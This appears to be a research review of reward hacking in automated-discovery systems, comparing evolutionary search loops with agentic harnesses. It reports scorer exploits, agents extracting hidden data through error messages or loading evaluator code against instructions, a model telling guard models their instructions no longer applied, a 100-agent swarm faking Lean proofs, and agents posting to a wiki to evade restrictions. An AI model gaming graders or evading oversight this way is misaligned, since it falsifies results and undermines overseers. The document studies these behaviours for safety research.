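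Exploits of this kind won 3 of the 120 runs on this task. In the worst of these runs, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. If the exploit arose once in each of the three runs and nowhere else, it arose independently about once per 8,000 proposals. Selection and copying then made it more than 2,000 times as common in the worst run. This estimate is rough because the exploit may have appeared elsewhere without surviving, and some parents may lead to it more often than others.

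Independent sampling apparently never found the exploit, or evolution's lead would have been smaller. The exploit may have depended on programs the loop had kept, but sampling could also have missed it by chance. If 1 sample in 8,000 is an exploit, a set of 8,000 samples will contain none 37% of the time.

Oved and colleagues also checked the other tasks.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs in which such a program scored highest |
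|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that sends none of the data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | False transfer prices supplied by the program | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing and Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 each |

The PRISM exploits were the most common, but the logs recorded how many requests each program answered, so Oved and colleagues could exclude them from the start. The false prices were the hardest to catch because Cloudcast's evaluator calculates a plan's cost from network data that the candidate submits. Running the program again gives the same wrong price, and only a comparison with the original network reveals the difference. On the two mathematical tasks, where the evaluators validate the output, the same model and the same three methods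 produced no exploits.

The choice of model may also matter. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of gpt-5-mini, all 118 winners on transaction scheduling placed every transaction, though three Cloudcast winners misreported their prices. If exploits had won 2.5% of runs, as they did with gpt-5-mini, the chance of seeing none in 118 runs would be about 5%. That suggests a real difference between the models, but three exploits are too few to be confident.

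### Google's advice on evaluators

Google treats scorer exploits as a routine risk for AlphaEvolve's users, and Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes three ways a score can go wrong. If the score adds up several parts, AlphaEvolve may raise one without improving the rest. If breaking a rule only reduces the score, a program may gain more from breaking it than it loses to the penalty. The evaluator may also return falsely high scores because of rounding or leaked test data. The recommended precautions include fixing random seeds, checking the final winners on data held back from the search, and running each program twice to see whether the output changes. The guide also advises users to be suspicious of a program that finishes within microseconds, since its answer is probably hard-coded.

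Fixed inputs allowed Ofria's organisms to evolve a special response to the test, so fixed seeds are risky without the check on held-back data. If a program performs a task at random half the time, running it twice would expose it in only half of cases.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends checking whether a program is safe to run, then whether it is correct, then how well it performs. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* puts structural checks before the evaluator runs the candidate's main code. This order matters for a candidate like the one that deleted GenProg's answer files, because a low score afterwards would not restore them.

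Google suggests a score such as −10,000 for candidates that fail verification, but it also recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four of five tests gets 0.8. Partial credit gives the search a signal from near misses, but it also allows an incorrect program to outscore correct ones if it performs well enough on the rest of the score. In transaction scheduling, subtracting 10,000 from the exploit's score would have left 11,277, still more than twice the best valid score, whereas replacing the score with −10,000 would have eliminated it. The evaluator could keep partial credit and still prevent this by giving it only for the number of transactions placed, and counting throughput only once the schedule is complete.

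Some of Google's precautions for AlphaEvolve make sense only if the proposer can read. Google advises users to keep the scoring logic in a file that the model cannot see. If AlphaEvolve keeps ignoring a penalty, it suggests stating in the problem description that solutions that break the rule are invalid whatever their score, an instruction that would have no effect on random mutation.

### Did the model recognise the error?

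AlphaEvolve's exploits may not be products of selection, because a language model does not mutate programs blindly. It may have recognised the evaluator's error and written the exploit on purpose, as it clearly did in at least one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues.

AlphaEvolve was given a new logic puzzle in which a program questions three guards, some of whom may lie, and then opens one of three doors to win up to $110. Cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged $83 because the guards could not reliably follow the complicated questions. AlphaEvolve identified this problem and reworded the questions, which raised the average to $94. It then proposed manipulating the guards instead, writing "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". Later versions falsely told the guards that their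 instructions no longer applied, and the average rose to $110.

The model had described this scorer exploit in advance. The outer loop also contributed by keeping the wordings that scored higher and building on them. AlphaEvolve also left comments in its code about the guards. Later prompts include earlier programs, so such comments can pass a diagnosis to a model that has no memory of making it.

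The guards were part of the evaluator, and the model could learn a lot about their weaknesses from their replies. A model can also infer a lot from the problem statement alone. When Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on classical inequalities, it often guessed the known best function within one or two attempts. They attribute this to AlphaEvolve recognising what the evaluator measured. A model that can do this could plausibly also notice that an evaluator omits a check.

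It is much less clear whether gpt-5-mini noticed the missing check in transaction scheduling. Leaving out transactions could be an ordinary bug that happened to score well. If the gap had been obvious from the prompt, one might expect more than three of the 120 runs to end with the exploit, since they all used the same task and evaluator. This is only weak evidence of an accident, because a model might also notice the gap and choose not to use it. The model's reasoning when it wrote the first program that left out transactions would be better evidence.

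The design rules out some ways of finding an exploit. A stateless proposer cannot look through files, try out a program before submitting it, or keep private notes. It can test for a suspected error only by submitting a candidate, and it can follow up only if the loop later selects that candidate for a prompt. It will therefore usually miss exploits that require several low-scoring experiments first. This fits with an audit, covered in the next section, that found no boundary violations by a stateless proposer.

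But the design does not stop a model from recognising an error in the material it receives and exploiting it in a single reply. The model can also leave comments for later calls, and its candidates can search for errors while they run. Hiding the scoring code reduces what the model can infer, though scores and error messages still give it some information. Removing comments from stored programs would make it harder to pass on a diagnosis, and a sandbox limits which files a candidate can reach. None of these measures would have stopped the transaction exploit if it began as a bug, but counting the scheduled transactions would have.

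## The two designs compared on the same tasks

A study could isolate the effect of where the search happens by giving the same model the same task in both designs and changing nothing else. The closest studies compare CORAL, AgenticEvolve and Vesper with OpenEvolve using the same model, but each changes several things at once.

### Performance on a kernel task

The task, which Anthropic published as a take-home test, is to rewrite a program that walks through a tree on a simulated processor so that it runs in fewer cycles. The starting version takes 147,734 cycles, and the best known result before CORAL took 1,363. Qu and colleagues ran both OpenEvolve and CORAL with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenEvolve reached 2,740 cycles after 363 evaluations, 12 of which improved on its best score. A single CORAL agent reached 1,350 cycles after 56 evaluations, 24 of which were improvements.

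A CORAL agent can do a lot of work between evaluations, so evaluations are not equal units of effort. Qu and colleagues also let each system run until it stopped improving, instead of giving both the same number of tokens.

The agent's advantage has no single obvious source. When Qu and colleagues stopped it from writing notes and reusable tools, though it still had the memory of its session, its result worsened to 1,601 cycles and it lost about a fifth of its lead over OpenEvolve. The agent tested 57% of its kernel attempts before submitting them, and 47% of the tested attempts were improvements, compared with 43% of all attempts.

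In a newer comparison, *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reran the task with Claude Opus 5 and equal spending on the model, and the gap was considerably smaller. The table gives the lowest cycle count each system had reached at three budgets.

| System | Who directs the search | $25 | $50 | $118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Fixed rules | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| EvoX | Rules that the system adapts | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
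| CORAL | Agent | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover | Agent | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |

Here OpenEvolve's final count is only 2% higher than CORAL's, whereas before it was twice as high. EvoX beats CORAL at every budget. AgentDiscover, which regularly replaces its agent with a fresh one that can query a database of all earlier attempts, beats all three. These are single runs, and the researchers were testing their own system. Still, the final gap between AgentDiscover and CORAL, which are both agentic, is about seven times the gap between CORAL and OpenEvolve, so the details of an agentic system's design can matter more than whether a system is agentic.

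OpenEvolve may also be a weak representative of outer-loop search. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared 30 search procedures with equal budgets on 12 combinations of model and problem. None was reliably best, and variants of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler alternatives. An agent that beats OpenEvolve may therefore not beat other fixed loops.

### Removing the agent's experiments

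Peng and colleagues provide a better controlled comparison with No-analysis, their configuration of AgenticEvolve without experiments. One task was to pack items into bins as they arrived. The table shows what percentage more bins each system's final program used than a theoretical minimum, averaged over five runs. A standard simple rule uses 6.55% more than that minimum.

| Model | AgenticEvolve | No-analysis | OpenEvolve |
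|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% | 5.54% | 5.74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% | 6.30% | 5.54% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% | 5.98% | 6.13% |

Without experiments, the agent also lost its advantage over OpenEvolve on the second task, scheduling jobs in a simulated workshop. Across both tasks, none of the six differences between No-analysis and OpenEvolve was statistically significant, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with five runs per group. The persistent session, with its memory and free choice of parents, therefore brought no measurable benefit on its own.

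In one bin-packing run, the agent invented 400 sequences of items before its first submission and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins too full to take even the smallest item. It then wrote a rule with 13 adjustable numbers and had a small program tune them on the invented sequences. This work took ten experiments, two of which ran out of time, and the first submission cut the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%. The evaluator's log records that submission as a single candidate, although the tuning program had tried many settings of the rule.

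Experiments use tokens, and AgenticEvolve used several times as many as No-analysis. With the same number of tokens, AgenticEvolve was still better at packing bins, but on the scheduling task No-analysis matched or beat it over most of the range its runs covered. Peng and colleagues did not test whether No-analysis would catch up with as many tokens as AgenticEvolve.

In a further experiment, the systems had to recover 12 known equations from data. AgenticEvolve recovered the structure of 11 with 316 submissions, and No-analysis recovered 6 with 3,988. One equation, for population growth, contains a periodic term whose frequency is hard to fit. AgenticEvolve's agents could run experiments, so they scanned possible frequencies privately, and two of the three islands had the exact equation in their first submission. One No-analysis agent, which couldn't run experiments, did much the same search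 through the evaluator. Starting with its 54th submission, it guessed at the frequency and used the returned scores to improve its guesses, until it had the answer at the 107th.

### Impossible scores in circle packing

Ishibashi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of circumvention. They ran Vesper and OpenEvolve on the 26-circle task, with two runs per configuration and 40 million tokens per run. The score is the sum of the circles' radii. It cannot exceed about 2.88 in a valid packing, because the circles' total area cannot exceed the square's area of 1. The table shows the highest score each system accepted when nothing checked for exploits, with the average number of candidates per run in brackets.

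| System | gpt-5.2-codex (stronger) | gpt-5.1-codex-mini (weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| Vesper, agents can query past attempts | Over 10 billion (742) | 2.63598 (90) |
| Vesper, agents cannot query them | Over 10 billion (452) | 2.63586 (110) |
| OpenEvolve | 2.54142 (1,510) | 2.48092 (1,487) |

Impossible scores appeared only when the stronger model worked as an agent. The same model produced none as a stateless proposer, despite writing two to three times as many candidates. The weaker model produced none in either design, so giving an agent full access to its workspace does not automatically lead it to exploit that access.

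The highest score in each of the two configurations shows that at least one candidate had an impossible score, but not how many did, since one exploit could have left many descendants. In other configurations, Vesper's reviewing agent barred suspected exploits from becoming parents. The reviewer flagged no candidates with the weaker model. With the stronger model, it flagged 7.8% of candidates when the agents could not query past attempts and 16.6% when they could.

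Since flagged candidates had no descendants, these percentages are closer to the rate at which the agents produced exploits by themselves. By the earlier estimate, an exploit that appears in 7.8% of proposals needs only about 2.6 nats of selection to become the standard result. If the flags are right, most of the search for exploits happened within the agents' own sessions.

The flags may be wrong, however. The reviewer was the weaker model in every configuration, and Ishibashi and colleagues give no error rate for it. It could have mistaken an unusual but valid program for an exploit, or missed subtle exploits, perhaps especially in candidates written by the same model. The lack of impossible scores without a reviewer supports the weaker model's count of zero, but only for blatant exploits. The reviewer also never examined OpenEvolve's candidates, and OpenEvolve's highest score rules out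 only exploits that would have beaten 2.54.

Two runs on one task are also very little data. Candidates within a run often descend from one another, so hundreds of candidates are not hundreds of independent tests. The difference between 7.8% and 16.6% could come from access to past attempts or from variation between runs.

The difference in file access is an even bigger problem for the comparison. Vesper's agents could read and change the evaluation code, while OpenEvolve's model saw only its prompts. Ishibashi and colleagues do not explain how the impossible scores arose. If an agent changed the evaluation code, that was a boundary violation, which OpenEvolve's model had no tools to attempt. If an agent submitted a packing that the evaluator wrongly accepted, that was a scorer exploit, which either system could have produced.

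The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because circle-packing evaluators can be quite robust, as Oved and colleagues' was. If Vesper's evaluator was equally robust, OpenEvolve had nothing to exploit, and the experiment mostly measured the effect of access to the evaluation code.

### Exploits without access to the evaluator

One task in the AgentDiscover study allows a rough comparison without this problem, because CORAL and AgentDiscover both keep the evaluator where the agent cannot open it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the usual evaluator for a signal-processing task rewards programs that do not do the task, and they corrected it without changing valid scores. All five systems used Claude Opus 4.6.

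| System | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| EvoX | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.817 | 0.764 |
| CORAL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.926 | 0.795 |

No system scored above 0.795 with the corrected evaluator, so AgentDiscover's 0.926 very probably came from a scorer exploit. CORAL and ShinkaEvolve, whose outer loop follows fixed rules, may also have gained from the error, but it is hard to be sure because the two columns come from separate runs. OpenEvolve's score rose by 0.087 after a correction that should only lower scores, which shows how much runs can vary. Only AgentDiscover's drop of 0.131 is clearly larger than this variation. An agent can therefore find a scorer exploit without seeing the evaluator's code, but one task is not enough to establish that agents do so more often than fixed loops.

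CORAL's results on other tasks are less informative about circumvention. Qu and colleagues corrected several evaluators before their experiments, including three that overlooked failed or invalid work. They do not report checking the candidates for exploits.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse experiment, keeping the coding agents the same and changing the outer loop around them. The agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The measure was the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

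The comparison used three outer loops. One branches out from the best version so far, another improves a single version step by step, and the third does the same but keeps the best version it has seen. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three. Codex had its largest gap with the loop that keeps the best version, and OpenCode with the branching loop. The outer loop made a difference for some agents, but no loop was consistently safer.

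Weaker models had larger gaps in this study, which seems to contradict Vesper, probably because the two studies measure different things. A weak model can fail the hidden tests because it cannot make the parts of a large program work together, and this counts towards the gap even if the model exploited nothing. The gap also includes clear exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs, but Zhao and colleagues' averages do not separate exploits from ordinary failures.

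### An audit of attempted access

Peng and colleagues checked whether any system had tried to reach data it was not given. They searched the recorded code, feedback and reasoning for suspicious operations and reviewed every match by hand. The most useful part of this check covers the 12 equation problems, which each system attempted once with the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison also included LLM-SR, an evolutionary system with a stateless proposer, and SR-Scientist, an agent with a tool for analysing data.

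| System | Data it may use | What the audit covered | Attempts to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR | None | 12,012 samples | None |
| No-analysis | None | 3,988 submissions | 14 submissions, in 6 of 12 runs |
| AgenticEvolve | Training data | 316 submissions and 1,857 experiments | Searches of the agent's own folder in 5 runs, and one search for the evaluator outside it |
| SR-Scientist | Training data | 66 candidates and 5,211 analyses | None |

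The 14 submissions came from persistent agents that could not run experiments. Thirteen tried to get information back from the evaluation through printed output or error messages. Some only tested whether anything would come back, which is not yet a boundary violation, while others tried to retrieve statistics about the hidden inputs. One submission tried to load the training data. All of these attempts failed, and each time the agent noted that it had received nothing and went back to the task.

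At the same rate, LLM-SR's samples would have contained about 42 such attempts. But the attempts cluster in certain runs, so counting runs is safer. If the two systems were equally likely to produce such attempts, the chance that all six affected runs would belong to No-analysis would be about 0.7%. The difference is probably real, but this result does not show that the agent's persistence caused it.

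The agents that could run experiments made fewer serious attempts. They searched their own folder, which was not a boundary violation because they had been given the folder, and found only the training data. The clear violation came after an error message showed where the evaluator was stored. The agent looked for the evaluator's code and tried to load it, although it had been instructed to stay within its folder. When this failed, it did not try again.

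One earlier No-analysis run, on the population-growth equation, did reach the training data. An error message revealed the evaluator's location, and later submissions on the same island found the data, analysed it, and sent the results back through further error messages. The answer then reached the other two islands through migration. Agents in six other runs looked for the data without finding it. Peng and colleagues reduced the error messages to one line, added a check that rejects suspicious programs, and repeated all the No-analysis runs. The results in the table come from the repeated runs. In the repeated run on this equation, the agent did not try to read any files and found the frequency by submitting guesses.

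The agent's memory probably mattered in the successful run, because each step depended on what an earlier failure had revealed, and the agent could remember failures that had scored nothing. A stateless proposer would have seen those failed programs only if the loop had selected them for its prompts. Migration helped by spreading the result but played no part in finding it.

The audit of the bin-packing and scheduling tasks covers 30 runs each of AgenticEvolve, No-analysis and OpenEvolve. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 revealed the evaluator's location, but no program used this information. Two No-analysis runs deliberately used error messages to retrieve results that their own programs had computed, but they retrieved none of the hidden data. In three experiments, AgenticEvolve's agents tried and failed to work out the hidden test cases from their scores. The audit reports no comparable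 attempts by OpenEvolve.

The agents may have ignored the evaluator's location because they didn't need it. They knew how the bin-packing and scheduling cases were generated and could invent their own, whereas the No-analysis agents had to find equations for data they could not see. Taking away the experiments and the data moved more of the search into the scored submissions and also gave the agents a reason to look for the data. The agents with the larger inner loop made fewer circumvention attempts, which counts against the idea that a larger inner loop always leads to more circumvention.

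The zero for LLM-SR has a serious weakness because the stored records contain only the function that the system extracted from each reply. The audit could not examine the rest of the replies or any of the model's reasoning, which totaled about 183 million tokens, or roughly 15,000 per sample. The model may have considered ways to reach the data and rejected them, or written code that the system discarded. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that no stored function contains an attempt to reach the data.

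### What changed besides the location

The two comparisons that seem to favour the stateless design differ in much more than who directs the search.

| Factor | Vesper's agents and OpenEvolve | No-analysis and LLM-SR |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agents remember one session, and in some runs can query past attempts; OpenEvolve's model has only its prompt | The agent remembers the whole run; LLM-SR's model has only its prompt |
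| Tools for running code | Only the agents | Neither |
| File access | Agents can open the evaluation code | Neither has direct access, but submitted programs run on the host machine |
| Feedback | Agents see the output of whatever they run; OpenEvolve's model sees what the loop includes | The agent gets a one-line reason for each failure; LLM-SR's model gets nothing |
| Model | Same in each comparison, with a stronger and a weaker one tested | Same, with only one tested |

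File access could explain most of the Vesper result, but not the difference between No-analysis and LLM-SR. If anything, LLM-SR had more opportunity for circumvention, because its programs ran in a process that held the test data in memory, without the check that Peng and colleagues had added for No-analysis.

Feedback more plausibly explains that difference. LLM-SR's model gets no information about failed programs, so it can't learn anything by making one fail. A persistent agent can submit a test, read the response and try something else. The zero may therefore mean that probing was pointless for LLM-SR's model, rather than that the model was less inclined to probe. OpenEvolve's model did receive detailed error messages in the bin-packing and scheduling runs, but only when the loop chose a failed program as a parent.

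The prompts also differed. AgenticEvolve's prompt forbids touching files outside the working folder, but this rule is in the description of the experiment script. No-analysis has no such script, so its prompt omits that description and the rule with it. No-analysis agents may have made some of their attempts because their prompt lacked the rule.

The effect of the design seems to depend on model strength. In Vesper, impossible scores appeared only when the stronger model ran as an agent. A study of one weak model could therefore find no difference between the designs, while a study of one strong model could lead readers to attribute everything to the design. The models in Peng and colleagues' experiments were all small and cheap, so their low rates of attempted access may not hold for stronger ones.

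### An experiment that would isolate location

A cleaner experiment would keep the model, the information and the opportunities equal, and change only whether a fixed program or the model controls the search. Suppose each system gets ten trial runs on practice data before every scored submission. In the outer-loop version, the model writes ten variants in separate requests, and a fixed program tests them and submits the best. In the inner-loop version, one agent decides what to try, how to use the results and what to submit. Both versions get the same rules, error messages and token budget, and both receive the complete history of earlier attempts in the same form.

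The experiment would also need something to circumvent, equally within reach of both versions:

- an evaluator outside the workspace, with one planted error that a candidate's output can trigger
- a decoy file that the rules place off limits, which any code that either version runs could open
- an alert that asks a person to review the run, which the same code could switch off

The alert matters because none of these studies gave a system a chance to resist correction. All of this would have to run in a sealed environment, with no real data and no connection to other systems.

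Researchers should count attempts among all proposals, before selection, so that copies of one exploit don't inflate the total. They should store every reply in full, including the reasoning, and check scores with a separate program instead of a model's judgement. They could then repeat the experiment without the history, to measure the effect of memory, and with a weaker model.

An experiment with two decision-makers, two levels of memory and two models would have eight combinations. If half of the runs in one combination and a tenth of the runs in another contained a circumvention attempt, about 20 runs of each combination would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time, or 160 runs in total. These would cost around $700 at the price of AgenticEvolve's most expensive bin-packing runs (about $4.50 each), and about $63,000 at the price of Vesper's runs with the stronger model ($391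 each).

The fixed program might submit more accidental scorer exploits than the agent, because it always submits the highest-scoring variant. The agent might make more attempts on the decoy file or the alert. If both versions had similar rates of all three behaviors, the differences in the existing studies would probably be due to access, memory or feedback.

A much easier first step would be to repeat the Vesper comparison with the evaluation code outside the agents' workspace and have the reviewer examine OpenEvolve's candidates as well. If the impossible scores disappeared, access to the evaluation code had probably caused them. If they continued, the agents must have found an error in the evaluator that OpenEvolve missed in about 1,500 attempts per run.

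## Agents that recognise a loophole

An evolutionary loop treats an exploit like any other high-scoring solution. An agent that understands why the score is high can look for similar errors and tell other agents about them, but it can also report the exploit or refuse to use it. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), Google DeepMind researchers describe an experiment at the company in which agents did all of this.

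### One flaw among 100 agents

The researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, a shared list of 71 conjectures to prove in Lean. Each agent had a mathematician persona and an isolated workspace. It could post on a public board, send private messages, and read a shared library, where the platform stored every proof the grader accepted. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, adds that the conjectures ranged from simple problems to open ones. The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit, but only the grader enforced this rule.

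In the first 57 minutes, the agents legitimately solved 37 problems. Then the grader incorrectly parsed a submission from an agent called prover-theta. The agent worked around this error and then noticed a bigger flaw. The grader checked that each theorem's text was unchanged, but not that its symbols kept their original meaning. An agent could therefore redefine the symbols so that an open conjecture became trivial while its text stayed the same. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used this flaw to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. The Lean community later checked the Riemann proof for this kind of change.

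This was a scorer exploit, because the agents submitted false proofs that the grader wrongly accepted. Neither account describes an agent trying to stop people from noticing or intervening. But prover-theta clearly recognised the error, since it recorded the discovery in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. It found the error by following up a failed submission, which a loop that keeps only high scorers would probably have discarded.

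The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on genuine proofs |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the flaw, 24 objected to it and 14 used it. All 38 ran the same model under the same rule, so the difference must have come from their personas, from chance, or from what each had seen before it chose. The Next Web reports that the behaviour also appeared in independent runs.

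### The library as an outer loop

The shared library followed a fixed rule of storing whatever passed the grader, valid or not, and making it visible to everyone, much like AlphaEvolve's database. Agents that browsed the library for good techniques found the false proofs, figured out how they worked, and wrote the method into their own reference files. In the Price equation's terms of invention and spread, prover-theta invented the exploit, and much of its spread came through the library.

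The swarm only partly resembles an evolutionary loop, because each agent chose what to read and whether to copy it, and some agents later passed the exploit on in messages. The exploit's spread therefore depended on the agents' decisions as well as on the library's rule, and two dozen agents that saw the exploit decided not to use it.

Their refusals made no difference to the score because, under a second fixed rule, the first accepted submission claimed a problem permanently. A genuine proof of a hard conjecture takes a long time, if it is possible at all, while a false one took moments, so 14 agents were enough to claim every remaining problem. If each agent that notices a flaw has a 63% chance of refusing to use it, the rate in this run, and the agents decide independently, the chance that ten of them all refuse is about 1%. A high refusal rate therefore does little to protect the result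 when an outer rule rewards whoever gets past the grader first.

The same rules also influenced the converts. One of them saw other agents' exploits pass without consequence and concluded that the warning in the instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up on honest work after repeatedly losing problems to false proofs. These agents seem to have treated the rule as a prediction about punishment, and when the prediction failed, the rule stopped affecting their plans. This fits the third premise of the argument about plan search, which concerns constraints that the ranking does not count.

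By contrast, an agent called prover-rho built a test file, confirmed that the flaw worked, and then declined to use it. It had found the highest-scoring option and rejected it, as Carlsmith wants AI systems to do when that option is forbidden. The refusal shows that a constraint can influence an agent's choice even when nothing outside the agent enforces it, though one refusal does not show that such a constraint is reliable.

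### What the objectors could and could not do

Besides abstaining, the objectors reported the problem and proposed remedies. Prover-beta audited the library, told three other agents that the proofs were fraudulent, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and wrote in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho posted a public warning, reported the flaw and quit. Prover-phi asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several objectors and some of the converts proposed repairs to the grader, according to Clark.

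Prover-phi also guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to test its alignment. The Next Web calls this guess correct but also reports that nobody had set out to test whether the agents would cheat. Even if the guess was wrong, it complicates the evidence, because an agent that suspects a test might object for that reason. But one recorded guess is not enough to explain 24 objections.

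None of the protests stopped the spread. The agents sent their reports to a channel that nobody read until the run was over. They could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. A person who read the first bug report could have paused the run within minutes and saved many of the 34 problems.

A selection rule never produces a report like that. The model in an evolutionary system could write one in its reply, but the loop extracts and scores only the program, and a program that avoids the exploit scores lower than one that uses it. Unless someone reads the replies, the refusal is lost when the low-scoring candidate is discarded. Refusals therefore matter only if the model is willing to make them and the surrounding system acts on them.

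The DeepMind researchers argue that repairing the grader would not be enough, because they expect exploiters to find new flaws faster than people can fix the old ones. They recommend giving agents ways to settle disputes and impose gradually stronger penalties, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources. Their general point seems right, but a better grader would have helped a lot in this case, because the Lean community already had a method for catching altered meanings.

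They also argue against cutting off communication. The exploit spread through the open channels, but those channels also let agents see the fraud and warn one another. Agents without a channel may also create one. Clark describes a group of agents, apparently from OpenAI, that were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post about 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and shared techniques for getting around their restrictions. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident.

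### How acceptance changes what other agents do

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separates the effect of seeing an exploit from the effect of seeing the grader accept it, which the swarm study cannot do. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the problem. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

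When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed its description in the record. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. With an added line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw these submissions cheated. Agents appear to treat acceptance as permission, but they can also learn how to cheat from the code of a rejected submission.

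Telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led some of them to cheat, even without an example to copy. Of the 68 lone agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told.

Vaid also tested two small open models that gave a single reply without tools, as a stateless proposer in an evolutionary system does. An accepted cheat made these models more likely to cheat too. A high-scoring exploit in one of AlphaEvolve's prompts might therefore show the model both that cheating is accepted and how to do it. The outer loop would then copy exploits that the model happened to write and also make the model more likely to write others. Vaid's experiments did not include such a loop, so this is only a plausible extension.

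Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then worked on a second problem with an empty record. When they stayed in the same session, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. Cheating therefore seems to carry over much more through a persistent session than through notes. A system that regularly replaces its agent, as AgentDiscover does, might limit this carry-over, provided that the new agent doesn't find the accepted cheat in the database.

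Vaid's results on warnings help explain why the swarm's objectors failed. When a cheat carried no label, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it had no label. DeepMind's library accepted every false proof immediately, so each warning came after acceptance. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

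Exploits also spread without any label, though less completely. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after one cheater was planted to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks, so the result also depends on the problem.

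The agent's behaviour depends even more on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58% of the time and gpt-4.1 86%. Vaid cautions that models may rank differently in other settings, since another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' exploits far more often than GPT-5.5.

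### How much agents differ from one model to another

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, provides a wider comparison. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table also includes rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

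| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All of these models worked as agents, yet the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Even among Google DeepMind's models, the rate varies nearly eightfold. Whether a system is agentic is therefore a very poor predictor of how often it will cheat. For the same reason, a comparison between the two designs could give quite different answers with GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

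More capable models do not reliably cheat more either. In the Vesper experiments, only the stronger model produced impossible scores, but on Gray Swan's tests one of the strongest public models cheats least. A strong model may be better both at finding exploits and at recognising that it should not use them.

The rates do not show which kind of circumvention is most common in each model. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. That is at least careless, but it has little to do with finding an error in an evaluator.

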